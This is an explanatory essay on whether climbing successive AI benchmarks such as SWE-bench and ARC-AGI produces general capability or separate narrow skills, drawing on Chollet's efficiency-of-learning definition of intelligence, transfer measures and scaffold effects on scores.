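# Whether climbing successive AI benchmarks yields general capability or a string of narrow skills

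## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare systems, and developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new release. Once the best scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers write a harder one and developers move on to it. This cycle has repeated many times, and people disagree about whether each success adds to a general ability that carries over to untested tasks, or adds one more separately acquired skill that is of little use elsewhere. The answer bears on whether systems that raise their scores on tests written by people could eventually improve themselves in all areas.

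### How a benchmark works

SWE-bench, for example, tests software repair. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They selected accepted changes that resolved a problem or request reported by a user and altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

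In each task, a model receives the user's report and the whole code repository as it stood before the fix. The report averages 195 words and the repository 438,000 lines. The model must edit the code to fix the problem. The human programmers' edits changed about 33 lines on average. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the deciding test checks that the function returns that expression.

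The model has no access to the tests. Some failed before the human fix and must now pass. Others already passed and must still pass, which catches edits that fix one thing but break another. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Automatic scoring of this kind is cheap and hard to dispute, but it limits what a benchmark can cover. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Test designers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A high SWE-bench score shows directly that a system passes these tests, but the claim that it can do a software engineer's job needs separate evidence.

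### How scores rise

The model in such a test is a large neural network that its developer first trained to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it takes two main forms. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on worked examples. CodeLlama, an open model, mostly produced placeholder text when Jimenez and colleagues asked it for repository-wide edits. After they fine-tuned it on reports and fixes from 37 other projects, the larger version solved 0.70% of SWE-bench. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A task that a program can score for a benchmark can usually serve for reinforcement learning too, so developers can also use a popular benchmark as a guide to what training data to collect.

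Scores can also rise while the model stays the same, because an agent benchmark measures the model and its scaffold together. A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the program around a model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) that makes it an agent, able to search files, run code and try again. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

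Transfer is improvement on tasks that played no part in producing the improvement. To test for it, researchers need held-out tasks, which are used in neither training nor selection. For this reason, Jimenez and colleagues took their training examples from projects outside the 12 in their benchmark. Selection matters as much as training because a developer who tries fifty scaffolds on one benchmark and keeps the best has fitted the agent to that benchmark, even if the model never trained on its tasks.

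### Saturation and the benchmark ladder

In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the leading agents solved 20%, and OpenAI and the benchmark's designers released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that professional programmers had screened for unfair tests and vague reports. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, reached about 76%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

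A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top models be statistically tied and that their scores be near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the models tie at a low score, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may still score higher. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They used this ratio, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or above, which they class as high saturation.

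That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, the standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks rather than the number itself. For a 500-task benchmark with the best model at 80% and the fifth at 76%, this gives an index of about 0.90, but using the full number of tasks would give about 0.10. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated. Their finding that private test questions gave no visible protection rests on only four private benchmarks, though it fits the idea that developers can learn a benchmark's style without seeing its answers.

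Leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts (Stanford HAI, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. In August 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described that measure as already saturated in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

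A benchmark ladder is a series of increasingly hard benchmarks that people choose and build. Developers take up the next one once the current one is nearly solved. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis, shows one such ladder. The firm's index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HLE-Diamond, while the page lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy", along with several tests that were standard a year or two earlier. In May 2026, the SWE-bench team also released a new benchmark, ProgramBench, in which models must write whole programs from scratch.

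### Two accounts of why scores rise together

Models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on many others in the same release. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In the common-ability account, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In the separate-skills account, or "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers improve each one separately because customers want all of them.

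Past AI systems have resembled each account. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Both accounts are idealised, and today's systems may lie somewhere between them, but the two accounts lead to different expectations on three points.

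Transfer is the most direct test of the two accounts. Training a model only on software repair should also raise its scores in law, mathematics and spreadsheet work if the common-ability account is right, but leave them roughly unchanged if the separate-skills account is right.

A test that no developer has prepared for should also distinguish the accounts. If one ability drives all scores, models should rank on the new test much as they do on the old ones, and a general advance should raise scores on it without special effort. The old rankings should predict the new ones poorly if skills are separate. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tests are unfamiliar to it. Epoch AI's best attempt at an unfamiliar test uses puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles, though Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that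 anyone post-trained them on the game. This is evidence against the strictest form of the separate-skills account, but it is weaker evidence about tasks without a checkable answer, where Epoch AI considers the degree of transfer unclear.

The answer also affects how much the next gain costs. If skills draw on a common ability, money spent on one also pays for part of the others, but if they are separate, the bill grows with the number of skills. In that case, in Epoch AI's words, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for". Systems could still become broadly capable this way for as long as investors keep paying.

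Rising benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a model has gained general capability or a collection of narrow skills. Google released Gemini 3 with a table that showed it ahead on nineteen benchmarks. A developer could achieve such results by finding one better training method or by buying a separate set of training data for each benchmark. Correlations between benchmarks don't settle the question either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and a single statistical dimension, or general factor, accounts for much of the variation among models. But models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI cautions, and this alone pushes correlations up. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing which tasks a developer worked on and how performance changed on the tasks it didn't.

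### Three kinds of transfer

The word "transfer" covers several results that differ greatly in how strongly they support general capability. The weakest is transfer to new tasks of the same kind, as when a model trained to fix bugs in some Python projects also fixes bugs in projects it wasn't trained on. This rules out memorised answers but is consistent with both accounts, because a narrow skill can also extend to new tasks of the same kind.

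The accounts disagree about whether gains transfer to other kinds of task, and how strongly a transfer supports general ability depends largely on how different the tasks are. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) estimates this difference from the steps that models write out while reasoning. It labels each step by type and compares how often each type occurs, using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy tasks. A gain that transfers from mathematics to code is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability than one that transfers from code to a field like law or medicine.

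The third possible result is that gains transfer to a system's ability to improve further. An agent that gets better at repairing software might also get better at rewriting its own scaffold, and the rewritten agent might then make an even better revision. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Wide transfer to other tasks does not guarantee it, since a model can improve at law and medicine without getting better at AI research. It also does not require wide transfer at every step, because a gain confined to AI engineering could help build a better next system.

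Part of AI research is deciding what to measure, and early evidence suggests that models do this poorly. In its November 2026 update, METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. An agent that can improve its scores on successive benchmarks may still depend on people to design the next one.

### The transferred share

Claims of transfer often rest on the bare fact that some other score went up. The transferred share puts a size on it:

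transferred share = gain on an untouched benchmark ÷ gain from optimising on that benchmark directly

Suppose a model scores 40% on a software benchmark and 30% on a spreadsheet benchmark. Its developer trains it on software tasks alone, and the software score rises to 60% and the spreadsheet score to 36%. The developer then goes back to the original model and spends the same effort on spreadsheet tasks, which raises the spreadsheet score to 50%. Software training raised the spreadsheet score by 6 points and spreadsheet training raised it by 20, so the transferred share from software to spreadsheets is 6/20, or 30%. A share near 100% fits the common-ability account, and a share near zero fits separate skills. The share is negative if training on one kind of task lowers the score on the other.

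The second training run is expensive, so researchers often use a measure that doesn't require it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) defines a Transferability Index, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain on the mathematics tasks that the training targeted. In the invented example, with software in place of mathematics, the index is 20% divided by 50%, or 40%. The index does not show how much the spreadsheet score could have risen with direct work. It also varies widely when the starting score is low. If the spreadsheet score had risen from 3% to 9%, the same six-point gain would have produced an index of 400%. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) acknowledges this sensitivity in a similar index.

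Transfer can also be strong in one direction and weak in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with data from one of four domains at a time: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by roughly 20 percentage points whichever domain supplied the data, though mathematics data gave the best final result. The transferred share was therefore high for mathematics but low for logic and puzzles, where scores hardly changed unless the training data came from those same domains. Results from one small model do not establish how larger systems behave. The mathematics gain may also partly reflect what the model had already learned from text, since training on any of the four domains produced it.

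## Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, not the efficiency of learning

Transfer experiments compare scores before and after training, but they don't establish what a high score by itself shows about a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that benchmark scores measure skill, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If he is right, two systems with the same score can differ greatly in intelligence, and a long run of benchmark successes may reveal little about how a system would handle a task its developers never prepared it for.

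### How developers can buy skill

People who play chess well learned it using an ability that could have helped them learn many other skills, so chess skill is a fair sign of intelligence in a person. In the 1970s many researchers expected the same to be true of computers. The psychologist Allen Newell thought that chess involved planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning, so a champion chess program seemed likely to need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, by searching through possible moves with chess knowledge that its engineers had written in. Chollet notes that neither the program nor what the engineers learned by building it was useful for anything except similar board games.

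A developer can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn, and Chollet describes two ways to do it. One is to build in knowledge about the task, which Chollet calls priors. An engineer who solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program has done all the thinking, and nobody expects the program to solve a different puzzle. The other is to supply more training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with the right action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough recorded play, the program could master any video game, because almost every situation would closely resemble a stored one. More recordings raise the score but don't help the program in situations unlike those in the table.

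OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is an example. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

In Chollet's view, a benchmark that combines many tasks still measures skill rather than the efficiency of learning if developers know the tasks beforehand and can prepare for each. The same is true of a series of benchmarks if developers can study each new one and collect data for it.

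The lookup table proves by counterexample that skill does not guarantee an ability to learn. Chollet also made the empirical claim that the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like such tables, but he allowed that later methods might generalise better. Showing that current models learn poorly therefore requires evidence about those models.

### Levels of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond situations they have already encountered. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including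 situations the system's creators could not foresee. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in any kitchen would have this ability.

Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet knew of nothing that had this ability except humans and possibly some other animals. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of tasks people can take on. He placed even the most advanced AI systems of the time at the level of local generalisation.

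Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where a situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is also new to the system's developers, so they cannot have built in a solution. Most held-out tests check only for system-centric generalisation. Every developer knows, for instance, that SWE-bench consists of repairing Python code. Chollet's measure of intelligence requires tasks that are new to the developers as well.

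### The formula

Chollet's formula separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. During training, the system receives situations from a task along with feedback on its responses, and uses them to write a program for that task. The evaluation then scores the finished program on new situations. A training algorithm for neural networks is an intelligent system in this sense, and the trained network that plays one game is a skill program. The system's intelligence is:

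I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system up to the required skill. The terms mean the following:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which one compares systems. Chollet holds that no system is intelligent except relative to some scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
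- A curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one course of training, and p(C) is its probability. A system that reaches the required skill only some of the time therefore gets a lower total.
- P stands for priors, the relevant information that the system has before training on the task starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that it receives during training.
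- GD is generalisation difficulty, which is higher the more the test requires beyond what worked in training.

To put numbers on the last three terms, Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Write H(S) for the length of S, the shortest program that solves the task. Write H(S | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use x as an input. Then:

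P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | current system) − H(S | current system, new data)] / H(S), summed over training steps

GD = H(S | shortest perfect training program, initial system) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start, so knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P. E counts a piece of information each time the system encounters it, until the system has learned it. A slow learner that must see the same thing many times therefore accumulates more experience than a fast learner, and its E can exceed 1.

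Generalization difficulty (GD) depends on the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. GD is zero if that program also solves the test. Chollet uses points on a line to show that the program can fail the test because it leaves out information the test requires. A system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The test point, −0.1, should be labeled "true", but this rule labels it "false". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one.

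### Two systems with the same score

In an invented example, two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and each then wins 80 of 100 test games. Before learning, both have a tenth of the information in the shortest program that plays this well.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 80% | 80% |
| Practice games | 50 | 5 million |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.9 | 4.9 |
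| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.01 |

System A learned the missing nine tenths of the solution at first sight, while System B had to see much of the same information repeatedly. System B's generalisation difficulty is also lower, because the simplest program that fits all five million of its games covers nearly every position in the test. Heavy practice therefore lowers B's calculated efficiency in two ways, and A's is fifty times as high. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has drawn a similar comparison between two students.

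A and B would look equal in a benchmark table, and they are equal for anyone who only wants an opponent at this card game. They should perform differently once the rules change or someone asks for a different game.

### Universal intelligence

An earlier formal definition has no such charge for experience. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, condensed about 70 existing definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

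Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Slow learning lowers an agent's score, since the agent misses rewards while it learns. But the formula doesn't adjust for what an agent already knew when it started. If systems A and B entered the card game after their practice, they would get equal credit for it.

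Legg and Hutter also wanted a single scale for every possible agent, without reference to humans, whereas Chollet considers a human frame of reference necessary. Legg and Hutter justify their preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe Legg and Hutter's measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

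### Objections and replies

No program can compute the terms of Chollet's formula exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every possible output. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the lengths of these shortest programs. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Theorists usually disregard this because changing the language alters lengths by no more than a constant, but Chollet divides one length by another, and a large constant can greatly change the ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 in one language. In another, where every length is a million units greater, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

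Chollet meant researchers to use computable approximations, and Gurevich himself doubts that the approach depends on its mathematical foundation. If two systems have similar priors and reach the same skill on the same unfamiliar tasks, researchers can skip the formula and count the examples or actions each system needed. Chollet recommends restricting comparisons in this way. But a language model and a person have very different priors, so the objection still applies to the comparison that interests people most.

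The choice of human-like priors can also look arbitrary. Chollet bases his tests on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that credits humans with innate assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers this reliance on human intelligence somewhat anthropocentric. Chollet argues that some such choice is unavoidable. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a system can learn well only within some range of problems. Human reasoning has a limited range too: people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest.

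This justifies choosing some range of tasks, but it does not show that puzzles built on four kinds of innate knowledge represent the range of human ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established what success on his puzzles would predict, and he compared his hopes for them with Newell's mistaken hopes for chess.

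Chen raises two further difficulties with defining intelligence as the efficiency of learning. First, studies suggest that children learn better than adults, which would imply that intelligence declines with age. Chollet's definition does depart from ordinary usage here, and he accepts this because he offers it as a guide for research and does not claim it is the only correct one. Second, learning curves can cross, as when one student learns faster up to 90% mastery and another learns faster from there on. Chollet's formula handles this by fixing the required skill, but the ranking of two learners may then depend on where the evaluator sets it.

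A more practical objection is that a system with enough skills may be general for most purposes, however it acquired them. A company that needs contracts reviewed and software repaired has little reason to care how much training that took. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, and define it as a model's expected performance across a distribution of tasks. They compared scores on ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle tests, with rankings from LMArena, where people choose between models' answers, and found that the model with the better puzzle score was not necessarily the one people preferred.

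Chollet concedes much of this. He considers task performance a good measure when the task as specified is all that anyone wants from the system. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, calls the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The remaining disagreement is about how often real work produces tasks that nobody prepared for. Average performance on a sample of tasks predicts future performance only while the future tasks resemble the sample. When they stop resembling it, more training is needed, and that training would cost less for a system that learns efficiently.

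Pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, raises a harder problem for counting experience against a system, because it may make the model quicker to learn later tasks as well as store knowledge. Dhar and colleagues support this with a theorem in which training on n tasks tightens the guaranteed limit on a model's error by a factor of about √n, or about tenfold for a hundred tasks. But the theorem assumes that all the tasks come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for an entirely new kind of task.

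Chollet's framework can accommodate a model that has learned how to learn, because he regards general learning strategies as part of intelligence and controls only for knowledge about the world and the task. On this view, a pre-trained model that masters a new game quickly deserves full credit if it did so by exploring well, but not if it had read a guide to the game. He admits that the boundary between learning strategies and knowledge is partly subjective, and it is also very hard to draw for a model trained on a large share of all public text. In his 2019 guidelines, he says that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every large language model from the tests on which ARC Prize now ranks them.

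### What follows for a benchmark ladder

If Chollet's argument holds, passing ten successive benchmarks shows that a system's developers can get it to perform ten kinds of task. Passing an eleventh benchmark of the same sort would add another skill, without showing whether the system has become better at learning. Harder benchmarks do not change this, because developers can also use training data or built-in knowledge to produce skill at hard tasks.

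The amount of data and engineering needed to reach each score would be more informative than the score itself. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 training examples to reach 80% on one benchmark, 20,000 to reach it on the next and 4,000 on the one after. The falling number suggests that the system is learning more efficiently, provided that the later tasks are as unfamiliar as the earlier ones were. A constant number would fit the separate-skills account better, but the scores would be the same in either case.

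A high score is compatible with any ability to learn, so Chollet's argument does not show that high-scoring systems learn poorly. Nor does it show that climbing successive benchmarks cannot produce general capability. The lookup table example shows that more data can raise a score without improving generalisation, but training on many varied tasks could still improve it. Experiments on transfer are needed to determine whether such training does so for large language models.

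The argument also does not rule out that AI systems could improve themselves through narrow gains in AI engineering, because developers can build systems that are skilled at research tasks with checkable results, as they can for chess. On Chollet's account, such a system would be least reliable on research problems that nobody had prepared it for.

### Chollet's position in 2025 and 2026

Chollet has kept nearly the same definition of intelligence since 2019 but has changed his assessment of AI systems. In 2019 he thought no existing machine-learning technique could make headway on his puzzles. By 2025 he credited test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to a problem while working on it, with the first significant progress. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model matched human performance on the puzzles.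 He still distinguished skill from intelligence, and likened skill to travelling on an existing road network.

Willison (2025) quotes Chollet as saying that a system which passes the first test, ARC-AGI-1, has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He added that a pass shows rather little about how much it has. Chollet remained sceptical of progress through scale alone. The abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) states that large-scale pre-training had plateaued on true generalisation.

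ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence because its score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete an unfamiliar game. Leading models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived.

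Performance improved rapidly within months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that the model had achieved AGI, which it now defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

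This was real progress by the criterion Chollet gave in April. But a count of actions covers only the experience a system gains inside a game, not what the model learned in pre-training or any practice its developers gave it on similar games. In his formula, the result suggests a small E but leaves P unknown.

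## ARC-AGI: three successive tests of learning something new

Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, released the second in 2025 and the third in 2026. All three present unfamiliar problems with little or no explanation, so a system has to work out the rules for itself. The best systems now score above 90% on every version in at least one setup. But systems that did well on one version did very badly on the next when it came out.

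### Grid puzzles in the first two versions

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and language models receive them as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. In this invented puzzle, 0 is the background:

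```
Example 1
1 1 0 0 0         2 2 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 1    →    2 2 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1         0 0 0 0 1

Example 2
1 0 0 1 1         1 0 0 2 2
0 0 0 0 1    →    0 0 0 0 2
0 0 0 0 1         0 0 0 0 2

Test
1 0 1 1 0 0 0
1 0 1 1 0 1 1    →    ?
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules: recolour the square, recolour the shape on the left, or recolour the largest shape. In the second example the recoloured shape is on the right and isn't a square, so only the rule about the largest shape fits both examples. The solver should therefore change the five connected cells in the middle of the test grid from 1 to 2. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering this one would not help with the others.

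ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required longer reasoning, with several rules to apply in sequence or symbols to interpret. A harder version of the invented puzzle might require recolouring every shape according to its size, using a key in one corner. People need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation tested the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, and the evaluation sets contain only puzzles that at least two of them solved, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

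### Games in the third version

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

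One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find a way through, learn how to deal with the guards, and predict where the patrols will go. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the game in a special setup where the model could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added programs for combat and for the patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

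The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, so a typical person might still be unable to solve them all.

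The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and have different mechanics by design, so practice on the public set should help less.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

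The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among players who completed that level, and beating it earns little extra credit. A model that takes 20 actions where the human figure is 10 scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 has 5/15. A model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the human figure on those levels, it scores 10%. The total is the average over all games, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model won 40% of them.

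### How the scores rose

The first successful method was program search. In 2020, the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private test set with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. In 2024, test-time training raised the private-set score to 53.5%. With this method, a model trains briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering, so its parameters change from one puzzle to the next.

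The next approach was long reasoning, in which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models write out many steps before they answer. This lets them consider a rule, find that it fails and try another. In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper treats scores below 5% as noise. Scores for other methods also fell sharply, from 17.0% to 1.6% for the 2020 program search and from 56.0% to 2.5% for a winning team from the 2024 competition.

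Scores on the second version then rose quickly. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private set, using a small model with test-time training and computer-generated practice puzzles. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, which put Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that refines its answers. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

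When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. A much simpler system had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a 2025 preview competition. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and it explored widely. The comparison is loose because the games were different, but it suggests that a specialised search program could get further than a general model that had hardly begun to explore.

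The table gives ARC Prize's official scores on the semi-private sets. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes that a model saves.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search from 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% | – |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% | above 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
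| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | – | 62.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which calls the model's 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad. The score was far above that of every earlier model but still far below people's. The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula exaggerates improvements in play, since a model that halves the number of actions it takes on a level can quadruple its score for that level.

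### Context management

On the same day in September, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same 55 games. This run used a scaffold called Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts the record of a game when it grows too long. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so a full record of earlier screens soon exceeds what a model can take in at once.

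The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter. Much of Astra's apparent inability to learn the games was therefore a failure to retain what it had already worked out.

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different scaffolds, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar scaffold effect for Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard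 had got past the first.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such help fair when it comes from general settings that are open to every customer and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The foundation had seen such scaffolds generalise poorly when researchers built some for three public games and then tried them on others. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

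### What the scores cost

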